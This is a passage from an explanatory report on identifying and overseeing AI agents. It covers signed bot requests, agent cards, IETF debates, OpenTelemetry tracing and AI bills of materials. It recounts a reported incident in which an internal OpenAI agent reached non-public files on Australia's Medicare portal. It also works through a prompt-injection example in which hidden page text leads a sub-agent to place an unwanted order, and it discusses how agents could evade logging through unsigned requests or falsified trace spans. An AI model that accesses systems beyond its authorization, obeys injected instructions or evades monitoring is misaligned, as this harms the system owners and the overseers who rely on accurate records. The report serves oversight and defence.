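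None of the listed parts covers the body of a request. To have its content covered, an agent that submits a form has to add a hash of that content and sign the hash too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated visitors only fetch pages, and requiring it would make every agent compute the hash before sending a request's content.

A site can also ask for a nonce, a value the agent may use only once, and refuse it the second time. As with WIMSE's proof tokens, this is hard to enforce when many servers share the work. The draft adds no rules on nonces and leaves enforcement to each site.

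Example.com cannot revoke a stolen key. It can remove the key from the directory, but a site with a stored copy will accept it until that copy expires, and Example.com has no channel for warning the site sooner. The sample directory in the draft allows storage for 24 hours, so a thief could pose as the sub-agent for up to a day after the removal.

### Status and use

The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth group on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the target for sending its main specifications for approval. Twelve days later, at a meeting in Montréal, several participants asked what problem the group was trying to solve. The chairs dropped the planned presentations to discuss that question, and one of them, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun", according to the IETF's minutes. The group returned to use cases at an interim meeting in 2026. The IETF's July agenda set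 aside 40 minutes each for the signed approach and a competing anonymous one. The group's version of the text by Meunier and Major is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027, so the April target passed without a finished standard.

Some companies have adopted signatures anyway. An explainer on a personal blog, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI signs the requests of its browsing agent, Operator, that Google is experimenting, and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel verify signatures. The report is second-hand and gives little indication of how much traffic is signed. Meunier and Major's draft provides some indirect confirmation, since it lets sites accept an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header because deployments still send it. They also note that most web requests have no signature.

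Verification by network providers could matter more than verification by individual sites. If cycling-news.example sits behind such a provider, the provider can check signatures and pass on the result, so the site doesn't have to write any software. The site then relies on the provider to identify who is visiting.

### Signed Agent Cards

If cycling-news.example had a sales agent, the sub-agent could negotiate with it through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for messages between agents. Google started A2A, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. An agent that accepts A2A requests publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that lists its name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods.

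The publisher can sign the card, though A2A doesn't require it. The signing software first puts the JSON into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature. The signature covers the whole card except the field that holds the signatures. A sub-agent with a trustworthy copy of the publisher's key can detect whether someone has changed the card, for example by replacing the address where the sub-agent should send orders.

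The signature doesn't cover the messages that the sales agent sends later, and it doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed on the card. It also helps the caller identify the agent it is calling, whereas a website needs to identify its caller. The sales agent has to identify the sub-agent through one of the login methods on its own card, such as OAuth, which again requires some prior arrangement.

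Web Bot Auth has a document with a confusingly similar name, the "Signature Agent Card", which describes the calling agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual draft from June, takes the card's fields from those that OAuth clients use to register.

### The attempt to form an agentproto group

In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group on agent communication protocols (agentproto). Proponents from Nokia, Huawei, Cisco, Alibaba and China Mobile wanted a protocol that would keep a task's context together when several agents take part and the user changes the plan midway, for example by canceling the hotel for a business trip but keeping the flight. They also wanted a framework for combining the protocol with identity standards from other groups, including WIMSE, OAuth and Web Bot Auth.

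Participants liked the idea better than the plan. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results for the shows of hands, which were not binding:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
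| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

It is odd that so many people supported the charter and rejected its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "correct" as "complete", which may explain some of it. The session ended without a new group, and the chairs took the charter back to a mailing list for revision. (The minutes are a draft, which a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from human notes and the session's chat.)

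Several speakers doubted that a new protocol was necessary, since A2A and MCP already manage context. Naveed Ihsanullah said that sessions end and credentials expire, and that an audit is only worth building if someone can identify who was responsible for an agent. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a separate building block or assume that another group was dealing with it, but the minutes contain no answer.

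### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

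| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reached the files. (It was early on 19 June in eastern Australia.) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia. |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. |
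| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident. |
| 24 September | The government announced it. |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery a day earlier, on 11 August, and counts 84 days between the access and the email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review of its models' past activity, which it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore traced the access to its agent through its own records. Services Australia afterwards checked its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's notice described. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed to detect the access.

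Signed requests would probably have saved a few days at the end of this sequence and little time before that. If OpenAI had signed every request and the portal had verified the signatures, the portal's log would have contained OpenAI's address from the first day. But nobody was looking for a problem in that log, and a signature doesn't raise an alarm. A visit from a known company might even have seemed reassuring. If the portal had alerted its staff to unusual behaviour by visitors, they could have found the incident in June and used the signature to identify whom to contact. The alert would have mattered more than the signature, because it also works for visitors who don't sign.

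OpenAI sent its email 29 days after its internal record, and no standard for identifying agents would have shortened that delay inside the company. The email then sat unread in a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Web Bot Auth doesn't solve that problem either, because it lets a site identify an operator but gives the operator no way to reach the right person at the site.

Signatures would have been useful once the agency had read the email, because staff could have searched the log for OpenAI's address and seen every signed request together. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also mentioned three other government websites that OpenAI's models may have interacted with, and their operators could have run the same search.

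All of this assumes that the agent would have signed its requests. It was an internal agent under evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and a company that signs requests from its public product may not do so for its experiments. An agent that is working around a restriction might also send requests through a tool that doesn't sign them. A search of the log would miss these unsigned requests, which are the ones that matter most. An operator could prevent this by signing all outgoing traffic at a gateway that the agent can't bypass, but Web Bot Auth doesn't require such a gateway.

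### Should agents have to identify themselves?

If voluntary signing misses the worst cases, regulators or websites might want to make it compulsory. Many of the objections at the Montréal meeting were about what happens to the web if agents can't visit it anonymously. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that checks what price a shop shows to an anonymous customer, run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price or block it. Samuel Schlesinger found this example very compelling.

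Other participants worried about who would benefit. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to cope and wanted the group to think about independent operators with few resources. Gillmor feared that the main effect would be a "fast lane" for large providers. Even Mark Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work, acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because sites will favour bots that have had time to build a reputation. Cooper also questioned whether identity is a good substitute for how a bot behaves, which is what sites care about.

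Meunier replied that he wanted bots to have fair access to the web. His draft with Major also answers some of the objections. Signing is optional, and they write that a site can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. They recommend that a key represent a company or a role, never an individual, so cycling-news.example could identify example.com but not Ana. The charter requires the group to address effects on the openness of the web.

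These replies are weaker than they look, since the draft lets each site decide how to treat unsigned visitors. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a practice in which a site watches for behaviour typical of bots and blocks visitors who show it unless they identify themselves. If enough large sites did this, signing would be compulsory in practice. Bots are a real problem for sites, though, and the paper cites Wikimedia's report that about 35% of its traffic comes from them.

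Eric Rescorla had argued in Montréal that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic instead of helping them single out particular bots. His draft with Barnes tries to do that in four steps:

1. An operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vets operators under a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the operator a signed endorsement.
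3. At each new site, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.
4. The site gives the agent a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

The site learns which anchor vetted the agent, but it can't tell which operator is visiting or whether two visits came from the same operator. It can still limit how much each agent takes. The Consumer Reports bot could pass as one of many vetted bots, though the shop might still show bots a different price than it shows people.

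Rescorla and Barnes accept that their method can't support auditing or lists of blocked bots. They also warn that an operator could collect several credentials if registration is cheap, and that the method hasn't yet had significant security analysis. With this method, the Medicare portal's log would have shown a visit from an agent vetted by a particular anchor, but the anchor couldn't have identified the agent. Investigators would have had to rely on IP addresses and on OpenAI being willing to come forward.

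A possible compromise is for the agent to send a pseudonymous key, not tied to any domain, with its request. A site could recognise the key on later visits and block it after bad behaviour, without learning who owns it. But the operator could generate a new key in a fraction of a second, so the block would stop only operators who wanted to keep the old key's reputation. In February 2026, Tommy Pauly asked the IETF's HTTP group whether to adopt a draft that includes this option.

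## What does an OpenTelemetry trace record about an agent?

Credentials and signatures help establish who sent a request, but they contain little about what the agent did before and after sending it. If Ana's ad-buying sub-agent buys space on the wrong site, someone has to work out which pages it read, which model it used and which tools it called, and in what order.

Engineers who run large websites have the same problem with ordinary requests, and many use OpenTelemetry to solve it. The project standardises how software records data about its operation and sends it somewhere people can search it. It began in 2019 as a merger of two overlapping projects, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). CNCF, which hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 and counted more than 1.36 billion downloads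 of its JavaScript package in twelve months. The declaration and the download count apply to OpenTelemetry as a whole, but the part for generative AI is much younger and still changing.

### How separate records become one tree

A span is the record of one operation, such as one call to a language model. It has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes, which are named values. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task. It comes together in five steps:

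1. When Ana's task starts, the OpenTelemetry library in the campaign agent generates a random trace identifier for the whole task and a random span identifier for the first operation.
2. Each operation inside the first one gets its own span identifier. Its span also contains the trace identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it.
3. Before the campaign agent calls the sub-agent, the library adds the trace identifier and the current span identifier to the request.
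4. The library in the sub-agent reads them and starts its own spans as children of the caller's span.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a store. Software there puts the tree together by following the parent links.

IBM's *OpenTelemetry(OTel) 지표*, an introduction in Korean, describes the handover in steps 3 and 4 as the way to connect two services' records in one end-to-end trace. Both programs must use the same format for it, and the usual one is W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It defines a header called `traceparent`:

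```
traceparent: 00-7c1e4b0a9d2f48e6b35a1f0c6d9e8274-e05b19c2a4d7f386-01
```

The first two digits are the version of the format. The long string is the trace identifier, and the shorter one is the caller's span identifier. The last two digits are flags, and `01` means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace.

This header is unsigned, so any program can send any trace identifier. A receiver can also ignore the header and start a new trace, as companies often do with requests from outside. If the advertising platform does that, its spans will have a different trace identifier from example.com's spans. Even if the platform keeps the identifier, it sends its spans to its own store, so example.com sees them only if the platform shares them.

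### What the generative-AI conventions cover

OpenTelemetry accepts any attribute name, so one developer could record a model as `model` and another as `llm_name`. Its semantic conventions prevent this by fixing the names. The conventions for generative AI give each kind of operation its own name:

| Operation | What the span covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually at a remote service | The agent's identifier, name, version and description |
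| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | The same, plus a conversation identifier and the requested model |
| `invoke_workflow` | One run of an arrangement of agents or steps | The workflow's name |
| `chat` | One call to a model | The provider, the requested and the served model, settings and token counts |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | The tool's name and type, the call's identifier, arguments and result |
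| `retrieval` | One search of a data source | The query and the documents found |

Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, adds planning and memory operations to the list. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports such traces.)

The conventions also say how important each attribute is. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in its April 2026 text, sorts the attributes of a model call into four levels:

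| Level | When the software records it | Attributes of a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | Operation, provider |
| Conditionally required | Whenever a stated condition holds, such as the value being available | Requested model, conversation identifier, type of error |
| Recommended | By default | Served model, response identifier, reason for stopping, token counts, temperature |
| Opt-in | Only if someone turns it on | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

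A span for a model call needs only two attributes to follow the conventions, and one of them, the provider name, can be misleading. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may record `openai` as the provider when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests the model names and the server's address as better clues to the actual provider.

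Most of what an investigator would want to read is opt-in. This includes the input messages, which are the whole chat history the model received, in order, including earlier tool calls and their results. A tool's arguments and result are also opt-in on the tool's own span. Tool definitions are opt-in partly because they can be very long.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a trace records an agent's name, identifier and version only if the application provides them. A slightly later text from the same month separates calls to remote agents from calls to agents that run inside the caller's process, and it no longer lists the served model among the attributes for remote calls. The caller often can't know which model was served. If example.com rents a sub-agent from a vendor, it may have no record of which model the sub-agent used unless the vendor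 supplies one.

MCP has its own conventions, which define one span for the agent that calls a tool and one for the server that runs it, so a complete trace shows both sides of the call. An agent can call a local MCP server without HTTP, and then there is no header to carry the trace identifier. The conventions therefore put the contents of `traceparent` in a metadata field of the MCP message. Wang warns that not every MCP implementation produces these spans.

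### Ana's task as a trace

In the earlier example, hidden text on a rates page led the sub-agent to place an 1,800-euro order at an obscure site. With content capture off, the trace could look like the one below. The columns on the right show each operation's start time and duration in seconds. An indented operation is a child of the one above it.

```

start  length
invoke_workflow ad_campaign                       0.0    46.0
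  invoke_agent campaign-agent                     0.1    45.8
      gen_ai.agent.version: 2.3.0
      gen_ai.conversation.id: conv_4471
    chat example-llm-latest                       0.2     3.1
        gen_ai.provider.name: example_ai
        gen_ai.response.model: example-llm-2026-09-15
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 1840
    execute_tool generate_image                   3.4    14.2
    chat example-llm-latest                      17.7     2.4
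    invoke_agent ad-buyer                        20.2    23.4
      POST /orders                               20.3    23.2
          service.name: ad-buyer
        chat example-llm-latest                  20.4     2.9
            gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 2210
        execute_tool fetch_page                  23.4     0.8
          GET                                    23.4     0.7
              url.full: https://ad-rates.example/cycling
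        chat example-llm-latest                  24.3     4.6
            gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 9730
        tools/call create_campaign               41.2     2.1
            server.address: ads.example.net
    chat example-llm-latest                      43.7     2.0
```

The `POST /orders` span is the first that the sub-agent's own program recorded. The `GET` span follows OpenTelemetry's older conventions for web requests, which don't depend on the AI conventions.

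Even without any text, the investigator can see from the tree that the sub-agent read one outside page and called the platform's "create campaign" tool 17 seconds later. The model's input grew from 2,210 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to 9,730 after that page, so the page probably added several thousand tokens. The requested model, `example-llm-latest`, is only an alias, but the served model's name gives the exact version.

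The investigator still can't see what the page contained or what the sub-agent ordered. They can visit the page's address, but the attacker may have removed the hidden sentence by then.

If content capture is on, the sub-agent's second `chat` span contains the page's text, including the hidden sentence, followed by the model's output, a request to order from the obscure site. The tool call's arguments contain the site and the amount.

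| Question | Capture off | Capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents and tools ran, and in what order? | Yes | Yes |
| Which version of the model answered? | Usually | Usually |
| Which page did the sub-agent read? | Yes, if web requests have spans | Yes |
| What did the page tell the model? | No | Yes |
| Which site did the sub-agent order, and at what price? | No | Yes |
| What did Ana ask for? | No | Yes, as the campaign agent received it |
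| Did Ana approve the order? | No | Only if the approval step has a span |
| Why did the model choose that site? | No | Not directly |

The last answer needs some explanation. A hidden instruction directly before a matching order is strong evidence, but the model might have chosen the site anyway. Wang notes that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning. (The conventions have an attribute for how many tokens the model spent on reasoning, which says nothing about their content.)

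With the captured messages, the investigator can test the hidden sentence's effect by sending them to the same model version 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, then counting how often the obscure site comes up in each set. This works only while the provider still offers that version, and only if the trace also recorded the served model and the settings.

Companies that sell tracing products make strong claims about what traces can show. Honeycomb (2026) says in its announcement of a timeline view for agents that engineers can "reconstruct the full decision path" of an agent. The announcement includes no measurements of how often engineers find the cause of a failure this way, or how long it takes. Judging by the table, the claim depends heavily on content capture, which is off by default.

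### Conventions that keep changing

The AI conventions have the status "Development", and a review of their history by the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the provider and reorganised the chat history. Before that, each message was a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that people found them hard to search. Version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 added workflows.

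OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its AI conventions on 5 May 2026, and it had 123 open issues by 22 May. According to Wang, version 1.42.0 of the core conventions marked the AI definitions there as deprecated in June because they had moved to the new repository. The attributes are still in use.

On 1 December 2026 OpenTelemetry's old overview, *Moved*, contained little more than a notice pointing to the new repository. The new repository may not have published a release. Wang reports that it had none as of 21 August, and the December notice doesn't mention one. If it hasn't, a company that wants to "comply with the OpenTelemetry AI conventions" has no numbered version of the current text to follow.

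The renaming makes old and new traces hard to compare. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists these replacements:

| Old attribute | New attribute |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system` | `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.prompt` | None, though `gen_ai.input.messages` now has a similar purpose |
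| `gen_ai.completion` | None, though `gen_ai.output.messages` now has a similar purpose |

Some values changed along with the attribute names. For example, xAI is `xai` in the old provider attribute and `x_ai` in the new one, so an auditor who searches the new attribute for the old value will find nothing.

Both sets of names can also occur in traces from the same day. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, the April 2026 overview, says that existing software that uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names by default, so that upgrades don't break people's searches. An operator switches to the new names with the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. If example.com had changed the setting for the sub-agent but not for the campaign agent, Ana's trace would contain both names. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss the campaign agent's three model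 calls, and a search for `gen_ai.system` would miss the sub-agent's two.

OpenTelemetry's general remedy for renaming is to include a schema URL in telemetry. The URL identifies the version of the conventions in use, and software can use the schema to translate old names into new ones. But in early June the new repository's front page gave its schema URL as "TODO", according to an unofficial copy of OpenTelemetry's page. Until a schema is published, a company can keep a dated list of which version each agent uses and translate the names when spans arrive at its store.

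### The agent's software reports on itself

In Ana's trace, the two agents' own programs produced every span. If an attacker takes over the sub-agent's program, that program can leave out a span, change an amount or invent a tool call that never happened. An ordinary bug can have the same effect. (Detecting changes to a span after it has reached the store is a separate problem, which calls for tamper-evident storage.)

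A prompt injection alone usually doesn't give an attacker this power, because the model doesn't write the spans. In the example, the hidden sentence changed the model's output, but the code around the model still recorded the resulting tool call correctly. This is a good reason to keep tracing out of the model's control, for instance by denying an agent that can run commands permission to change its tracing settings.

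Example.com can collect a second record of what happened from software the agent doesn't control. If all the sub-agent's requests pass through a gateway, the gateway can record its own span for each. The budget service can record the reservation it received, and the platform has an order and an invoice. An invoiced order with no matching span in the trace would then be a warning sign.

A crash can leave gaps in a trace even when nobody is hiding anything. A program normally sends a span only after the operation has ended, and it sends spans in batches. If example.com stops a misbehaving sub-agent by killing its process, the last few spans may never leave the machine, including the one for the operation that was still running. If there is time, it is better to revoke the sub-agent's access first and let the program send its remaining spans before shutting it down.

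### Calls that leave no span

Ana's trace records nothing between 28.9 seconds, when the model finished its answer, and 41.2 seconds, when the sub-agent called the platform. The sub-agent reserved the money with the budget service during that time, but nobody had added tracing to that part of its code. An investigator can tell from the times that something happened, but if the missing call had taken a tenth of a second, there would be no visible gap.

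Adding tracing to software is called instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work this takes for an agent framework, a library that developers use to build agents. Someone has to find where tracing code can be attached, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and repeat the work when the framework changes. This takes so much engineering time for each framework that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do it. The agents propose a plan and write the code, a program called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. Weaver's check helps catch wrong names, but it can miss an operation that nobody thought to trace.

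Another approach is to record calls from outside the program. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. Such a tool could have recorded a span for the call to the budget service even though the sub-agent's developers forgot to add one. The project suggests starting with request rates, errors, response times and the connections between services. These data would show that the sub-agent called the budget service, but probably not what the agent was trying to do.

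An uninstrumented service in the middle of a task can split the trace in two. If the campaign agent calls the sub-agent through an older program that doesn't pass on the `traceparent` header, the sub-agent starts a new trace, even though no span is missing. The conversation identifier can help match the two traces if both agents record the same one, and a transaction identifier in the access token could also help.

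### Sampling loses most runs

Busy systems produce so many spans that companies often keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry's libraries keep everything by default, but an operator may choose to keep, for example, 10% of traces. That is enough to measure how fast a website responds, but someone investigating a particular order would find its trace missing nine times in ten.

The chance of sampling a bad run rises slowly as incidents repeat. If the sub-agent places one bad order in each of four runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. It takes 29 bad runs for the chance to exceed 95%.

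In the simplest kind of sampling, software decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it and passes the decision along in the last two digits of the `traceparent` header. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that software should supply in time for this decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The sampler can't use these attributes to determine whether the run will end in a large purchase.

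Tail sampling selects which traces to keep after they finish. Example.com could keep every trace that contains an error or a call to `create_campaign`, and a tenth of the rest. It would need to hold all spans in memory until each task ends, which is easy for a 46-second run but takes far more memory for an agent that works for days. The simpler remedy is to turn off sampling for any agent that can spend money or change important data. A company has far fewer such runs than page views, so the cost may well be acceptable.

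How long a company keeps its traces matters as much as how many it keeps. OpenAI recorded its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal about eight weeks after it happened, during a review of past activity. A company that deletes traces after 30 days would already have deleted any traces of that access.

### The agent's name is only a label

OpenTelemetry's conventions describe `gen_ai.agent.name` as a human-readable name "provided by the application". A developer types it into the code, and nothing checks it. Two teams could both call their agent `ad-buyer`, and an attacker's program could also use that name. Honeycomb's product requires an agent name, and the company advises users to give each agent in a workflow a unique one, so uniqueness depends on whoever sets up the tracing.

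The application also supplies the `gen_ai.agent.id` attribute, although it looks more reliable. OpenTelemetry's example value resembles the identifier that a hosted service assigns to an assistant. The conventions don't require a link between this ID and a workload credential.

Example.com can add such a link itself. When the sub-agent connects, the budget service checks its certificate and can then record the verified identifier, such as `spiffe://example.com/marketing/ad-buyer`, as an extra attribute in the service's own span. The sub-agent could write the same identifier into its own spans, but that would again be only the sub-agent's claim about itself.

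### Prompts, personal data and secrets

Capturing content makes a trace much more useful, but also much riskier to keep. Ana's messages might contain a customer's name or mention an unannounced product, and a tool result might contain an API key that someone left in a document. Engineers often have broad access to traces because they need them to fix faults, so captured content can reach many people who couldn't have opened the original files.

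The conventions have become stricter about capturing prompts and outputs. An earlier edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture them as long as users could turn the capture off, citing privacy and data size among its reasons. The 2026 texts make capturing this content opt-in and warn that messages are likely to contain personal data.

Turning off content capture doesn't remove every secret. The `url.full` attribute in Ana's trace is harmless, but a web address can contain a login token or a customer number. Captured content can also repeat the same information in several places. If example.com hides the arguments of the `create_campaign` call but keeps the chat history, the next model call may still contain those arguments.

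Operators have several ways to limit the damage, each with a cost for investigators:

- Software can filter or shorten messages before it records them. If it keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, the hidden sentence on the rates page may be in the part it cut.
- A program between the agents and the store can mask patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. It will miss a secret that doesn't follow a known pattern.
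- The agents can send content separately from the trace. Wang describes an opt-in event that holds the chat history and parameters independently of the main trace, though not every programming language supports it yet.

The separate event seems the best fit for oversight. Engineers could search the spans every day while only a few investigators could open the messages, and example.com could delete the two on different schedules. It would have to set these access rules and deletion dates itself, because the conventions define only the format of the data. It would also have to do this and turn on content capture before an incident, because content capture can't be turned on for a run that has already finished.

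## What do bills of materials disclose about a model or an agent?

The trace of Ana's task gives the exact version of the model that chose the advertising site. An investigator may also want to know who trained that model, on what data, and whether it is a modified copy of someone else's. A bill of materials can record this information, which traces don't include.

### A list of ingredients

Manufacturers have long used bills of materials to list the parts of a physical product. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from thirteen other countries, applies the idea to software. An SBOM is a nested, machine-readable inventory of a program's components. If the ad-buying sub-agent's program uses forty open-source libraries, each of which uses others, the SBOM lists the name, version and producer of every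 library and shows which libraries include which others.

The July 2026 edition adds each component's hash and licence to the minimum elements, along with details about the list itself, such as the tool that generated it. Authors are also expected to mark missing information as unknown, so that readers can tell a known gap from an oversight. CISA applies these elements to AI software too, but leaves AI-specific additions out of scope.

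An ordinary SBOM can list a language model as a file with a name and a hash. That identifies the model but explains little about it, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has set. Suppose example.com stops using a hosted model for the sub-agent and runs its own. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) called open-base-8b and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on 12,000 past advertising orders. An overseer would now have several new questions:

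- Which version of the base model did the company start from, and does its licence allow this use?
- Do the 12,000 orders contain customers' names?
- What did the developers intend the model for, and where does it perform badly?

In 2023 CISA took the view that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Developers already disclosed some of this information in model cards, which describe a model's intended use, test results and limits. But model cards are mostly free text and describe the model apart from the software around it. The two main SBOM formats have therefore added fields for models.

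### One model in two formats

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and is also a standard of the industry body Ecma. It has covered models since version 1.5. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Its version 3.0, released in April 2024, added an AI profile and a Dataset profile, each a set of fields for one purpose. An older version of SPDX is an ISO standard, but the version with the AI fields was still going through ISO approval when *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) described its development.

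The table shows where each format puts the main facts about the sub-agent's model.

| Fact | Entry for this model | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | ad-buyer-model 2.1 | `name`, `version` | `name`, `packageVersion` |
| Maker | example.com | `manufacturer` | `originatedBy` |
| Source | The company's model store | `purl`, `externalReferences` | `downloadLocation` |
| Base model | open-base-8b | `pedigree`, `ancestors` | A `descendantOf` relationship |
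| Kind of model | Transformer | `architectureFamily`, `modelArchitecture` | `typeOfModel` |
| Training method | Fine-tuning on labelled orders | `approach` | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` |
| Training data | 12,000 past orders | `datasets` | A dataset entry and a `trainedOn` relationship |
| Intended use | Choosing advertising packages | `useCases` | `informationAboutApplication`, `domain` |
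| Known limits | Weak on rates pages in German | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation` |
| Test results | Accuracy on 500 held-back orders | `performanceMetrics` | `metric` |
| Licence | The base model's licence terms | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense`, `hasConcludedLicense` |

Very few of these fields are required. CycloneDX's schema requires only a type and a name for each component. The format records a model's training data, uses and limits in a model card object. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, says every model "SHOULD" have one, but a file without it is still valid.

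SPDX requires more fields, but they are mostly general. Its AI profile requires five of its 20 fields, all of which could apply to any software package: the version, supplier, download location, release time and primary purpose. The Dataset profile requires six of its 18 fields, and only the type of data is specific to datasets. A company can therefore publish a valid bill of materials in either format without disclosing the base model, the training data or any known limits.

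The formats also express descent differently. CycloneDX puts the base model inside the derived model's own entry:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "ad-buyer-model",
  "version": "2.1",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-base-8b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/open-lab/open-base-8b@4f1c9e..."
    }]
  }
}
```

The `purl` (package URL) is a standard identifier that gives a component's place of publication, name and version. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, uses a hash to identify each version, so the string after the `@` identifies one exact version of the base model.

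SPDX gives each model its own entry and connects them with a separate statement, shortened here:

```
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "from": "https://example.com/bom/ad-buyer-model",
  "to": ["https://example.com/bom/open-base-8b"]
}
```

Either method works for a chain of several models, as long as each developer recorded the previous step. The ancestor's version also matters and is easy to leave out. The CycloneDX guide's own example of a derived model omits the version from the identifier of its ancestor, Meta's Llama.

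Another example in the guide lists the learning approach of Qwen-7B, a language model that Alibaba trained on a large body of text, as "supervised", which means learning from labelled examples. "Self-supervised" looks like the right value under the guide's definitions, because such a model learns by predicting parts of the text from other parts. Validation software would accept either value.

CycloneDX allows a short description inside the model card instead of a full dataset entry when the data can't leave the company. Example.com could use this to disclose that it trained a model on past orders without publishing the orders.

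### How the SPDX fields came about

Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write the SPDX profiles. In retrospect, they describe the work as action research, a method in which researchers help change a practice and study the change. The working group formed in 2021 and met weekly. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom had attended more than six.

The group considered 103 candidate fields and says it kept 36, although the 20 model fields and 18 dataset fields add up to 38. It tried to capture everything in early drafts, but practitioners objected because most organisations don't keep such detailed records, so the group asked for less detail. For example, the profiles have one `knownBias` field for whatever the developer has documented, rather than a list of every possible form of bias.

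The researchers then checked the result in four ways:

| Check | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with laws and ethical standards | The fields could hold 13 of 14 items for registering or testing high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. | The authors did the comparison, and some medical-device items fit only into free-text fields. |
| Comparison with published use cases | The fields could hold all 46 requirements that the authors drew from eight studies. | Outside reviewers approved of the method but wanted more time for a full check. |
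| Interviews with ten practitioners | The fields covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment. | The interviews ended in mid-2023, before agents were common. |
| Trial at a large software company | The fields covered the company's internal checklists and could supply 60% of the fields in a model card. | It was a single company. |

The interviews are the most convincing of these checks, because the researchers didn't show participants the proposed fields beforehand. The results mostly concern whether the format has a field for a fact, not whether anyone will fill it in. In the company trial, though, automatic tools could fill 40% of the fields for third-party models, and people had to find the remaining information themselves or leave those fields blank.

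### The G7's minimum elements

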